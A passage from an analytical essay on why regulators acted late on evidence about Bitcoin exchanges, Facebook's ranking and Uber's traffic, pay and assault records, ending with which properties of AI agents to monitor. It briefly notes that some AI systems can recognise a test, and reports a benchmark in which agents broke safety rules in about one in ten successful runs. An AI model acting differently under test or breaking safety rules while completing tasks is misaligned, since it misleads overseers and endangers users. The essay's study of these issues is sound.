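Bruce Schaller, a former city transport official who had helped prepare the study, came to a different view a year later. In *Unsustainable?*, he wrote that the apps at first grew mostly by taking passengers from yellow taxis. After June 2015 their ridership tripled to 500,000 people a day, and most of the new passengers would otherwise have walked, cycled or taken public transport. In 2016 the apps added 600 million miles of driving, and from 2013 to 2016 they added about 7% to the miles driven in the most congested districts.

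On this account, the 2016 study was correct but measured traffic too early. Ridership that triples in about 18 months grows roughly 6% a month, so the apps probably had about a quarter more riders when the city published than in the months it had measured. Some evidence supports the city. The mayor's office reported in September 2016 that central Manhattan traffic had slowed by 11% since 2013, a figure quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *It's Settled* (2017). If that figure is comparable with the earlier one, most of the slowing came before the apps' fastest growth, which fits the study better than it fits Schaller's claim that the apps were a prime cause.

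The city's forecast is harder to defend. Even in a scenario where the apps kept growing by drawing people off public transport, the city predicted only modest extra congestion by 2020. Average weekday speeds in Midtown fell from 6.1 miles an hour in November 2010 to 4.3 in November 2018. The apps were not the only cause, but by 2018 hired cars other than taxis made up nearly 30% of Manhattan's traffic.

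The study is therefore one of the misread signals, mostly because of how officials used it. They relied on three months of data on a service growing 6% a month to settle a question about the next five years. The city advised against a cap "at this time" and asked for fuller data, but did not say at what date or traffic level it would reconsider.

In August 2018, 37 months after the city dropped the first cap, the council stopped issuing most new licences for a year. Uber was much bigger by then, but limiting licences had become politically easier. Several taxi drivers had killed themselves that year, and the trip records had changed the argument about traffic. The delay meant that the city froze a larger fleet. The number of hired cars had grown from fewer than 40,000 in 2010 to about 115,000, and pending applications added another 5,000 by May 2019.

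The freeze was also a weak remedy for traffic. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation estimated that limiting licences would cut the time hired cars spent in the Manhattan core at the evening peak by 4%, while limiting empty cruising to 31% of driving time would cut it by 21%. Hired cars made up about 30% of traffic, so these cuts would amount to roughly 1% and 6% of all traffic. The city adopted the cruising limit, but a state court struck it down in December 2019.

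### San Francisco counts the cars from outside

California regulates the apps at the state level, so San Francisco could not license them or limit their number. The state commission treated the companies' yearly reports as confidential. Uber had also failed to give the commission all the data it asked for, including where trips began and ended, and paid a $7.6 million fine for this in 2016.

The city's transport authority turned to researchers at Northeastern University in Boston, who worked from what the apps show every passenger:

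1. The apps display free cars nearby, so the companies' servers have to send out those cars' positions. The researchers requested the positions across the city every five seconds for six weeks in the autumn of 2016.
2. When a driver accepts a trip, the car vanishes from the display. The researchers counted that point as the pick-up.
3. When the trip ends, the car reappears, which marks the drop-off.
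4. They removed duplicates, since many drivers work for both companies, and assigned each trip to the shortest route between its two points.

The method has some error. A driver who accepts a trip still has to reach the passenger, which took about three minutes on average, and a driver who logs off also disappears. But it gave the city its first count. In 2017 the authority reported that the apps accounted for 15% of all vehicle trips within San Francisco, twelve times as many as taxis.

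In *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) used these records to estimate how much of the city's worsening traffic the apps had caused. To work out what 2016 would have looked like without the apps, they used San Francisco's own traffic model, which its designers had calibrated to 2010, when the apps barely existed. They ran it with the population, jobs and roads of 2016 to predict the traffic that ordinary growth would have produced.

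The next step was to turn measured speeds into traffic volumes. Engineers relate the two with the formula

*T* = *T*₀ × (1 + α × (*V* / *C*)^β)

where *T* is the travel time on a stretch of road, *T*₀ the time when the road is clear, *V* the traffic, *C* the road's capacity, and α and β are constants fitted to the type of road. Erhardt and colleagues solved it for *V*, which gave the traffic implied by the measured travel times on about 1,450 stretches of road at up to five times of day. They then compared the change since 2010 with three things: the growth the city's model predicted, the number of app cars, and the number of pick-ups and drop-offs.

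Each app car added about 0.69 of a car to the traffic, which means that about a third of them replaced other vehicles. Each stop on a major road disrupted the kerb lane for about 145 seconds, although a passenger needs only about a minute to get in or out. Setting the app terms to zero gave the middle row of this table:

| Average weekday | Miles driven | Hours of delay | Average speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
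| 2010 | 4.92 million | 64,863 | 24.0 |
| 2016 without the apps (modelled) | 5.28 million | 79,449 | 22.9 |
| 2016 with the apps | 5.56 million | 105,377 | 20.9 |

Delay rose by 62%, compared with 22% in the model without the apps. That was a rise of 40,514 hours, of which ordinary growth explains 14,586 and the apps explain the other 25,928, or 64%. The apps account for only 44% of the extra miles, but their share of the delay is larger because their cars drove mostly downtown, where one more car slows many others, and often stopped in traffic lanes.

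The main weakness is that the estimate of the apps' share depends on how well the model captures everything else. If San Franciscans changed their habits after 2010 in a way the model does not include, on the same streets and at the same hours as the apps' cars, the method would count the result as an effect of the apps. Uber suggested freight deliveries and tourism as other causes. Erhardt and colleagues answered the tourism objection well. Visitor numbers grew by 22%, but visitors make so few of the city's trips that this adds at most 1%. They had no data to test the growth of online shopping, so they could not rule out freight deliveries. The formula also describes traffic on any single street only crudely, and the results may not apply to cities that are less dense or have worse public transport.

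The city's transport authority, which had an interest in regulating the apps, funded Erhardt and colleagues, though the team published its data for others to check. An earlier report by the same researchers attributed about half of the slowdown to the apps, according to the University of Kentucky's *Uber, Lyft Contributing to Congestion in Major US City*. Half to two thirds is a fair range for the apps' share of the slowdown, and the conclusion that they made traffic worse is more certain than either figure.

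A 2016 study by Li, Hong and Zhang had found the opposite, that congestion fell in American urban areas when Uber arrived. They recorded only whether Uber operated in an area, so a city with fifty Uber cars counted the same as one with twenty thousand. Without trip data, they could hardly have measured Uber's presence more precisely.

After the 2018 report, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Our latest research on ride-hail vehicles and congestion* listed a future ballot measure to tax ride-hail trips among the city's plans. Voters approved the tax in November 2019, and it took effect in January 2020. That was more than five years after the state gained the power to demand trip reports in 2014, and two and a half years after the city's own count. The companies withheld some of the evidence, and the rest went to the state rather than the city.

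### Two answers about pay

In 2015 Jonathan Hall, an economist at Uber, and Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist whom Uber had hired as a consultant, published *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners in the United States*. They used the company's payment records and a survey of 601 drivers. Across the cities they compared, Uber drivers took in about $19 an hour and taxi drivers about $13. In New York, Uber drivers took in about $30. Nationally, about half of Uber drivers worked 15 hours a week or less, and many valued choosing their own hours.

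Those earnings were before fuel, insurance and wear on the car, as Hall and Krueger acknowledged. Parrott and Reich subtracted these costs in *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers* (2018), a report for the city's taxi commission. They used the companies' records for a week in October 2017 and found that the median Uber driver earned $14.17 an hour (The New School). According to the New School's *New Report Supports Minimum Pay for App-Based Drivers in New York City*, 85% of drivers earned less than the commission's proposed minimum of $17.22, which was meant to match a $15 wage for an employee.

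The two studies differ partly because they subtract different costs. In the time between them, Uber also cut its New York fares and many more drivers joined, so each had fewer passengers per hour. The flexibility that Hall and Krueger stressed mattered less in New York, where most drivers were not part-timers, according to Oversharing's *James Parrott tells the inside story of the first-ever pay floor*. Parrott also called the industry "incredibly inefficient".

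A regulator had evidence about driver pay before Parrott and Reich began their work. In January 2017 Uber paid $20 million to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Uber had advertised a median income of more than $90,000 a year for New York drivers, but the agency put the true figure at $61,000.

New York's taxi commission adopted a pay rule on 4 December 2018, in force from 1 February 2019 (Parrott, Reich and colleagues, in *The New York City App-based Driver Pay Standard*). The lag was about two years. The rule sets a minimum payment for each trip, which at the start was

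payment = (0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) ÷ *u*

where *u* is the share of working time that drivers spend with a passenger. With *u* at 58%, a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes must pay (4.73 + 8.61) ÷ 0.58, or $23. If the companies kept drivers busy 70% of the time, the same trip would have to pay only $19. The division by *u* makes waiting time costly to the companies, so a rule about pay also gives them a reason to put fewer empty cars on the street. They responded partly by locking drivers out of the apps at quiet times, which shortens the unpaid wait but also takes away some of the flexibility.

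Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020) analysed 500 million trips for *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* and found that driver pay rose by about 9% in the standard's first year. Fares rose slightly, but not much more than in Chicago, which had no pay standard. The comparison with Chicago is useful because two of the three researchers had designed the New York policy.

Where no regulator collects pay records, drivers can sometimes collect their own. European and British data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) combined data that 258 British drivers obtained from Uber, covering about 1.5 million trips. In the year after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, Uber's median cut grew, and on some trips it reached 50%. Passengers paid more, and drivers'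 real hourly pay, which had been roughly flat since 2016, fell.

The drivers volunteered, so they may be unhappier or worse paid than most, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a larger number of drivers. Still, Uber itself supplied the records. It began showing drivers its average weekly cut only in December 2024, and it does not break this down by trip.

### How the companies became hard to regulate

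In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule requiring ride-hailing drivers to be fingerprinted, after Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Both companies left the city. They returned a year later, when the Texas legislature gave the state sole authority over ride-hailing. By 2018, about forty states had passed laws that overrode local ride-hailing rules to some degree, often with the companies' help. Ride-hailing therefore became entrenched in the United States between about 2015 and 2017, one to three years after California officials could first have asked for useful data.

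Uber also hid its real service from inspectors in a number of cities for several years, the *New York Times* reported in March 2017. Uber said it would stop. When a company can recognise its inspectors, as some AI systems can recognise a test, an inspection that finds no problems is poor evidence that there are none.

The largest fight was over whether drivers are employees. California's law AB5, in force from January 2020, presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work lies outside its usual business. Under it, Uber and Lyft would have owed drivers overtime, sick pay and expenses. Together with delivery companies, they spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which voters passed in November 2020 with about 59% of the vote. The measure makes drivers contractors and guarantees them 120% of the minimum wage, but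 only for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it. It is very hard to amend, because the legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to do so. California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

The voters may have been right even though the campaign was lopsided. Many drivers said they preferred contractor status, and employment might have meant fewer drivers and fixed shifts.

In Britain, two drivers won their case against Uber at an employment tribunal in October 2016. Uber appealed until February 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the company's drivers were "workers", a status between employee and contractor that carries a minimum wage and holiday pay. The court counted all the time a driver was logged on and willing to take trips as working time. Uber counted time only from when a driver accepted a trip, so the dispute about waiting time continued.

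The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for people who are self-employed only on paper to claim employee status. It also requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them. Workers can ask for a human to review a significant decision, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms, many of them outside ride-hailing.

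Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted three, leaving out Lithuania. Among the other 23, Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. But unions warn that some governments plan to use the change to weaken existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

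### Assaults and the company's own numbers

Insurance was the first safety problem to lead to a rule. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver in San Francisco who was waiting for a request hit and killed a six-year-old girl, Sofia Liu. Uber said its insurance did not apply because the car had no passenger. California then passed a law requiring insurance coverage while drivers wait for requests, which took effect 18 months after the crash.

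Figures on sexual assault took much longer to appear. In December 2014 a driver raped a passenger in Delhi, and the city banned Uber. The same month, prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles sued the company for exaggerating how well it screened drivers, and they later listed 25 drivers with criminal records whom its checks had missed. These cases showed that assaults happened, but only Uber could count them, and it published its first count in December 2019. The count covered 2.3 billion trips in the United States in 2017 and 2018, and included 5,981 reports in the five most serious categories, 464 of them of rape.

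The California commission had asked for details of such incidents, but Uber refused, arguing that disclosure would violate victims' privacy. Some victims' advocates shared this concern. A judge fined Uber $59 million in December 2020. In 2021 Uber settled with the commission for about $9 million and agreed to provide the data in anonymous form.

Later disclosures showed that Uber's assault count depends heavily on which categories of conduct it includes. Uber's three safety reports list 12,522 serious assaults between 2017 and 2022, or about one in 500,000 trips. In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported from court records that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct in the same years, or about one in 16,000 trips. Uber said that about three quarters of these concerned less serious conduct, such as comments on a passenger's appearance. The remaining quarter is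 roughly 100,000 reports, eight times the number in the safety reports, though some may be false or duplicates. Neither rate shows whether the apps are more dangerous than taxis, because taxi regulators rarely publish comparable counts.

Juries have split on whether Uber is responsible for assaults on passengers. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Uber had been negligent but that its negligence was not a substantial cause of the assault on a passenger. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix awarded $8.5 million to a woman whose driver had raped her. It held Uber liable for the driver's conduct but did not find the company itself negligent.

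Ride-hailing may reduce road deaths. Several studies that used only the date Uber arrived in each city had reached contradictory results. In *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021), Anderson and Davis used Uber's trip counts for small areas and estimated that ride-hailing had cut American traffic deaths by 4%, mostly on nights and weekends. Here the company's data supported it, which is a reason for companies not to treat every request for data as an attack.

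| Property | First usable signal | Who held it | First binding rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, New York | July 2015 | The city | August 2018 | 3 years |
| Congestion, San Francisco | 2014 | The companies and the state | January 2020 | Over 5 years |
| Driver pay, New York | January 2017 | Uber, then a federal agency | February 2019 | 2 years |
| Sexual assault, California | 2014 | Uber | 2021 (data only) | About 7 years |

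### Trip records as the price of a licence

New York shortened its lags by requiring companies to file data in order to operate. Schaller's report, the pay study, the 2019 traffic study and the evaluation of the pay rule all used these records. Uber could have absorbed a fine as a cost of business, but it could not dispatch cars from a suspended base.

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *TLC Publishes 2016 Factbook* (2016) notes that the city began collecting ride-hailing trip records regularly only in 2015, four years after Uber arrived. The 2016 study therefore had no true baseline, and its records were less complete for the apps than for taxis. The city did not require drop-off locations until 2017. If the city had required the start, end, distance and empty time of every trip from the first car in 2011, filing would have cost the companies very little, since their software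 already logged all of it to calculate fares.

With those records, an analyst could have rechecked the 2016 study's main claim every month by adding taxi trips and app trips together. If the apps were only replacing taxis, the total would stay level. The city could have agreed in advance to hold another vote on the cap if the total rose by, say, 10% and taxi speeds fell further. At the growth rates Schaller reported, that would probably have happened during 2016, about two years before the council acted.

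Uber's privacy objection deserves an answer, because an earlier data release by New York supports it in part. In 2014 the city released records of 173 million taxi trips with the licence numbers scrambled, and a programmer unscrambled them within hours. Others then matched trips to photographs of celebrities getting into cabs. The city later published broad zones instead of exact addresses. A regulator can keep the exact locations and give vetted researchers access under conditions like those in the EU's Digital Services Act.

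Pay and complaints belong in the same filing. New York added fares and driver pay to its reporting requirements for the largest companies in 2019. Complaints of assault need more care. The regulator should define the categories so that a company cannot shrink the total by reclassifying reports, and the filing should name a victim only if the victim agrees.

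## What the three cases show about missed signals

The public list of failed Bitcoin exchanges, Facebook's internal memos and Uber's records all contained usable warnings well before any binding rule. The table lists ten properties relevant to governance from the three industries. Where the kind of miss is "none", a body that could act on the signal did so fairly promptly. The EU rule in the two Facebook rows is the Digital Services Act.

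| Property | First usable signal | Who held it | Kind of miss | First binding rule | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals take payment in Bitcoin | June 2011 | Journalists and senators, then the FBI | None | March 2013 (US) | 1¾ |
| Exchanges lose customers' coins | End of 2011 | Anyone who read the trade data and forums | Seen by the wrong body | June 2015 (New York), April 2017 (Japan), December 2024 (EU) | 3½, 5, 13 |
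| Suggestions lead users to extremist groups | 2016 | Facebook; the public from 2020 | Withheld | August 2023 (EU) | 7 |
| Feed ranking rewards outrage | 2018 | Facebook; the public from 2021 | Withheld | August 2023 (EU) | 5 |
| Hate speech spreads in Myanmar | November 2013 | Outsiders, then Facebook | Seen without will to act | None in Myanmar | – |
| Apps slow traffic, New York | July 2015 | The city | Misread | August 2018 | 3 |
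| Apps slow traffic, San Francisco | 2014 | The companies and the state | Seen by the wrong body | January 2020 | Over 5 |
| Low driver pay, New York | January 2017 | Uber, then a federal agency | None | February 2019 | 2 |
| No insurance between rides, California | End of 2013 | The public | None | Mid-2015 | 1½ |
| Drivers assault passengers, California | 2014 | Uber | Withheld | 2021 (data only) | 7 |

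### Knowledge or power

Regulators acted on three of the ten signals but not on the other seven. Companies withheld the evidence in three of those seven. In two more, the evidence reached a body with a different job, such as the FBI, which studied the Mt. Gox hack as a crime problem. In Myanmar, Facebook had the warnings and did too little. New York was the only case in which the responsible officials had the relevant figures and misread them, so it is the closest in the table to a failure of knowledge.

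A strict reader could classify the loss of customers' coins as an unseen signal, because nobody counted the failed exchanges until 2013. Even with that change, only two of the seven would be failures of knowledge.

Secrecy accounted for 12 of the 19 years of delay in the three cases where companies withheld evidence. Four of the seven years for the group suggestions passed before the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, three of the five for the ranking weights before Haugen's disclosures, and five of the seven for assaults before Uber published a count. Once the evidence was public, rules followed within two or three years, about as fast as New York acted on driver pay. The disclosures were not the only cause, since the EU was already drafting its law when Haugen's documents appeared.

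Collingridge's claim about power therefore explains the three cases better than his claim about knowledge, but not quite in the form he gave it. He expected a technology to be too hard to change by the time its harms were clear. Facebook's business fits, because it had a billion users four years before Monica Lee's finding. The exchanges don't fit, because they stayed easy to regulate for at least five years after the first signal. New York fits even less well, because the city gave up on limiting Uber's fleet in 2015 and succeeded in 2018, when the fleet was larger.

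Officials most often lacked the power to see the evidence. In most of these cases, the people who had the knowledge did not get it to the people who had the power to act. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) makes the related criticism that the dilemma identifies a timing problem without explaining what causes the ignorance.

The dating method is biased towards this conclusion, though, because a property gets into the table only if somebody left dated evidence of it. A harm that nobody has detected cannot appear, so the "unseen" kind will always look rarer than it is. For example, nobody has yet measured whether the 2018 ranking weights changed what politicians write. If they did, the table omits a failure of knowledge that has lasted eight years.

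### Parson's prediction

Parson predicts that risks with a familiar mechanism will be fairly easy to manage and that risks depending on how people respond will be hard. Seven of the ten rows have familiar mechanisms, such as more cars slowing traffic or people stealing deposits entrusted to them. But the lags in those seven rows range from 18 months to 13 years, so familiarity alone predicts very little.

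The successes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* mostly involved pollutants, which outsiders can measure. A chemist can sample the air outside a factory fence without asking the owner. An official on a San Francisco kerb could not reliably tell an Uber from other private cars, and the number of Ubers was recorded on a company server. The city knew what to measure because the mechanism was familiar, but it still had to get the measurements.

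Facebook, by contrast, noticed early signals even though ranking belongs to the hard type. It saw a fall in Indian app use within about three months of changing its ranking weights, and its staff were asking about outrage within the year. Software makers record how people respond to their products, so a risk that depends on behaviour can be easy for one party to measure. But Parson is right about the harm itself, because the best experiments still give conflicting results on whether ranking changes political attitudes, and Facebook's staff did not know either.

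The table sorts better by whether a body with power to act could read the evidence from the start. In the four rows where one could (criminal use, insurance, driver pay and New York traffic), the lags were three years or less, and every other lag was at least three and a half years. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Only a body with power can write a binding rule, so the sorting is partly circular, and it is easy to find a pattern in ten rows when the lags are already known.

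### Lobbying, divided jurisdiction and honest disagreement

Lobbying is a rival explanation. In 2015 Uber ran television advertisements and mobilised its drivers and customers against New York's cap, according to Bloomberg News' *New York approves first U.S. cap on Uber, app-based cab drivers* (2018). David Plouffe, a former adviser to President Obama, led the effort (Newsday). But New York was Uber's largest American market (CNN (2018)), so the company had as much reason to fight in 2018, and it lost then despite being bigger. Lobbying probably has more effect when a government has little data of its own, but it can also succeed against good data, as it did when Proposition 22 passed in 2020 despite plentiful evidence on driver pay.

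Divided jurisdiction explains San Francisco better. Rules that the California Public Utilities Commission adopted in September 2013 required ride-hailing companies to file their first trip reports a year later, listing the date, time, zip code and mileage of each ride. The reports would have given the city a count of rides, though not the location of traffic jams. But a footnote let the companies file in confidence, because the commission accepted their argument that disclosure could put them at an unfair disadvantage. The city attorney later had to subpoena Uber for reports it had already filed with the state, according to Justia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Uber Technologies, Inc*.

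The commission withdrew the footnote in March 2020, two months after the city's ride tax took effect. It reasoned that Uber and Lyft no longer had any competitor who could use the reports against them (California Public Utilities Commission, *Decision on Data Confidentiality Issues Track 3*, 2020). The companies kept claiming trade-secret and privacy protection, and Lyft argued that disclosure was an unconstitutional search and a taking of property. The commission did not order the release of most of the 2021–2024 trip data until August 2025 (California Public Utilities Commission, *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality*, 2025). Companies may round times to the nearest half hour and remove exact coordinates and drivers' names.

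This footnote is itself a small example of the dilemma of control. If the commission had left it out in 2013, it would have had to argue with two young companies. Undoing it took twelve years, because the companies had grown large and had come to rely on it. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge thought official secrecy was one of the things that keep people from discovering expert bias.

Cryptocurrency had a similar problem at the federal level. The CLARITY Act would set market rules through two agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (Revell, *Trump crypto meeting signals US 'not going to slow down'*, 2026). The Senate voted to advance a market-structure bill only in September 2026, nearly fifteen years after the first usable signal about customers' coins (The News International, *US Senate advances landmark crypto bill to set new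 digital asset boundaries*, 2026). No American agency supervised Facebook's feed, so divided jurisdiction does not explain the missed signals there.

Some of the delay came from honest disagreement. Ride-hailing had benefits, probably including fewer road deaths, and in 2015 it was reasonable to doubt that the apps were slowing New York down. But the City of New York had already calculated in its own study that if 11–13% of taxi and app trips became shared rides, a switch to shared rides by less than 1% of public transport riders would be enough to cancel the traffic savings. Fortune (2016) reported that even before the study was published, a source had said Uber's growth could eventually affect congestion.

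Parson mentions a theory that fits this episode well. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued in 1993 that when nobody knows how many fish a fishery can sustainably yield, political pressure leads to larger catches. New York was unsure about growth, and after Uber's campaign the city decided in favour of it.

Disagreement about harm can't fully explain the lags either, because the longest one in the table is for the loss of customers' money, which nobody argued was harmless.

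### What it cost to act early

Some governments acted sooner than others, and the harm from acting early depended mostly on what they required. Uber's ridership tripled despite New York City's demand for trip records. New York State's BitLicense drove businesses away without protecting Gemini's customers. Japan's cryptocurrency industry survived the country's registration law, which probably helped FTX Japan's customers recover their coins. Because of its fingerprint rule, Austin lost both major ride-hailing services for a year and eventually lost its authority over them.

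These comparisons are rough, since a place that acts early may simply have better officials. Still, the data requirement was the cheapest of the four measures and produced the most useful evidence.

It also let New York check its own promises. The New York City Mayor's Office (2018) expected the pay rule to raise drivers' take-home pay by about 20%, but the first-year evaluation found a rise of about 9%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because take-home pay is what remains after expenses, but the rule may well have achieved less than the city promised. New York City Council's *L.L. 2018/147* (2018) provided a similar check on the licence freeze, limiting it to twelve months and requiring the taxi commission to report to the council every three months while it lasted.

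### What a fair test would need

All three technologies are in this comparison because harm followed, so it leaves out cases where public alarm was out of proportion to the danger. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists such moral panics, including those over novels, comic books, film, radio, cable television and video games. A table of these cases might contain several officials who had all the evidence, acted quickly and were wrong. False alarms also do harm. Hansen and Tickner found that the harm from their four confirmed false alarms was mainly economic, although the 1976 swine flu programme also led to some deaths.

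The evidence is also mostly American. Lawsuits, leaks and congressional hearings in the United States bring out company records that might stay hidden elsewhere, which may partly explain why "withheld" is common in the table. Without them, the same episode would look like a lack of knowledge.

A fair test would start from warnings instead of harms. Researchers could take every consumer technology that prompted a legislative hearing in several countries over a few decades, whether or not it turned out badly. One team would date the evidence and record who held it, using only documents from the time and without learning the outcome. A second team would date the rules. Blinding would fail for video games, because the first team would already know the outcome, but it might work for obscure products.

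Three technologies are far too few to show whether governments are more likely to act quickly on warnings that a responsible agency can read. Suppose governments act within three years on 80% of the true warnings that an agency can read and 40% of those it cannot. A study would need about 23 harmful technologies with each kind of warning to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would also need a set of harmless technologies to show how often quick action was a mistake.

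### Rules that carry over to a new technology

Collingridge thought that people could avoid big mistakes by learning from a class of similar decisions, even when they knew little about the technology in front of them. On the evidence of these cases, a regulator facing a new product should:

- Make operating records a condition of doing business, from the first customer. New York did this, and Schaller noted in 2017 that in most of the country the apps' effects were hard to measure.
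- Decide at the start who may read the records, and put an end date on any confidentiality. California's footnote had none.
- Bring in the agency responsible for the people who stand to lose, even if it has received no complaints. The consumer bureau had 14 complaints about virtual currency when Mt. Gox collapsed.
- Set a date to measure again whenever a finding is reassuring, and bring it forward if use is growing fast. New York's 2016 study had no such date.
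- Where harm depends on how people respond, require a comparison group from launch. Twitter's 1% is the only one in the three cases that lasted for years.

The first of these rules has the best support, because New York and San Francisco dealt with the same companies at the same time, and only New York had the records. Each of the other rules is based on one episode.

AI agents will test how quickly regulators can respond. Uber had to recruit drivers city by city, and New York still took four years to ask for regular records. A software company can switch on an agent for all its existing customers in a day. The quickest rule in the table took 18 months, while TerraUSD collapsed only 11 months after the similar coin Iron did. With lags like these, the duty to keep and hand over records has to be in place before the first warning sign appears.

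The small number of suppliers should help regulators, as it does in nuclear power and aviation. A few companies train the models behind many AI agents, so a regulator could cover much of the market with a few data orders, although these would not cover models that anyone can download. Large suppliers can also influence the rules in their favor. *Law Proofing the Future* predicts that companies the size of Google and Facebook will shape the laws meant to constrain them, and California's footnote is a fair example of this.

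Agents also change much more often than a taxi service does. New York's 2015 figures went out of date because Uber grew, but figures on an agent can go out of date without any new users if its maker replaces the model. Meta's emergency measures caused a similar problem for the 2020 election studies. A record of what an agent did is therefore of little use to a regulator unless it also identifies the version that did it.

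## Which properties of AI agents to watch

### How far agents have spread

On 8 September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends email and shops for its user. By 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and about a quarter of them used it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

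OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, the same month. At first they required a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). On 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026). Dots are also on by default in ChatGPT's Enterprise accounts (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), so some office workers have an agent they never asked for.

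Those figures come from the companies. Software is the one field where outsiders can count agent use themselves, because coding agents leave traces on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched projects for agents' configuration files and for commits (saved changes) signed by an agent. Two related papers, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) and *Agentic Much?* (2026), give earlier figures.

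| Date | Projects | Share with agent activity |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Existing projects | 15–19% |
| Early 2026 | 128,018 existing projects | 22–29% |
| April 2026 | 127,670 older projects | 26–33% |
| April 2026 | 12,794 projects created after August 2025 | 72–76% |

The lower figure in each range is based on visible traces of agents, and the higher one includes an estimate of hidden use. Among new projects with agent files, 73% also had commits signed by an agent, so the researchers assumed that about 73% of all projects using agents have signed commits. Of the 5,114 new projects without agent files, 30% had signed commits. Dividing 30% by 73% gives about 40%, or 2,062 projects, compared with 1,510 counted directly.

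The sample leaves out small and obscure projects, and many of its new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, so the 72% is probably too high for new software in general. A single configuration file is also enough to count as activity.

### What a test before release can settle

The watch list should cover properties of AI agents that matter for governance and that tests before release cannot measure. A regulator cannot decide what to do from the number of users alone.

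Tests can provide a good deal of information about AI agents. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks set among messy files and conflicting records. It used five harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 53,100 runs. The best model passed 62.5% of its attempts. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that 2,589 of the 26,151 runs with a correct result, about one in ten, broke a safety rule along the way. Checking only the results would have missed these violations.

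The researchers based ShellBench's tasks on more than 10 million requests from people already using AI, so nobody could have written the benchmark before agents and chatbots spread. ShellBench also leaves out how often people make each request, how closely they check the work, and whom the agent deals with.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar reason for starting Dots with a small group. He said the feature needs a lot of computing power and a limited release would also help the company learn how people use it (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

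### The freedom users give their agents

AI agents ask permission for some actions, but over time users often approve these requests without checking them or turn them off. A tester who has used an agent for a week cannot know what a customer will allow after a year.

Feed ranking posed the same difficulty, because nobody could predict users' responses from the formula. Some of those responses also continued after the ranked feed was gone. Permissions granted to AI agents may last in the same way, because a user who grants one while the agent is working well has little reason to revisit it.

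The number to track is the share of an agent's actions that run without a person's approval, calculated separately for people who have had the agent for a month, three months and a year. An overall average can hide increases in this share among long-term users. Suppose a million early users let 10% of actions run unapproved at first and 30% a year later, while nine million newcomers start at 10%. The average is then only 12%, although the early users' share has tripled. The separate figures will overstate the increase if people who lose trust stop using the agent, so its maker should also report how many users in each group have stopped.

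OpenAI now asks users to approve each purchase by a Dot, its AI agent, with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the company expects people to delegate more of their buying over time, so a regulator should not assume the scan will remain. In coding, people already make only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, though they make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Shoppers may behave differently.

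### Payments and other actions that are hard to undo

Thefts from Bitcoin exchanges did so much damage because nobody could reverse the payments. Agents' purchases are mostly safer. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature for Dots, hides the card number from the agent and keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). An email sent to the wrong person or a file deleted without a backup has no such protection.

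A test can measure how often an agent gets such an action wrong. In one group of ShellBench tasks, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect invoice payment 40.3% of the time, according to the Chinese-language news report *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張子恆, 2026). The total harm also depends on how many payments people hand over to agents and how large those payments are, and there is no data on either until people use the product.

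Meta has disclosed that the average Muse purchase is over $200, but estimating total spending also requires the number of purchases. Spending in the first six weeks would be about $200 million if one user in ten had bought one thing, and about $3 billion if every daily user had bought something each week.

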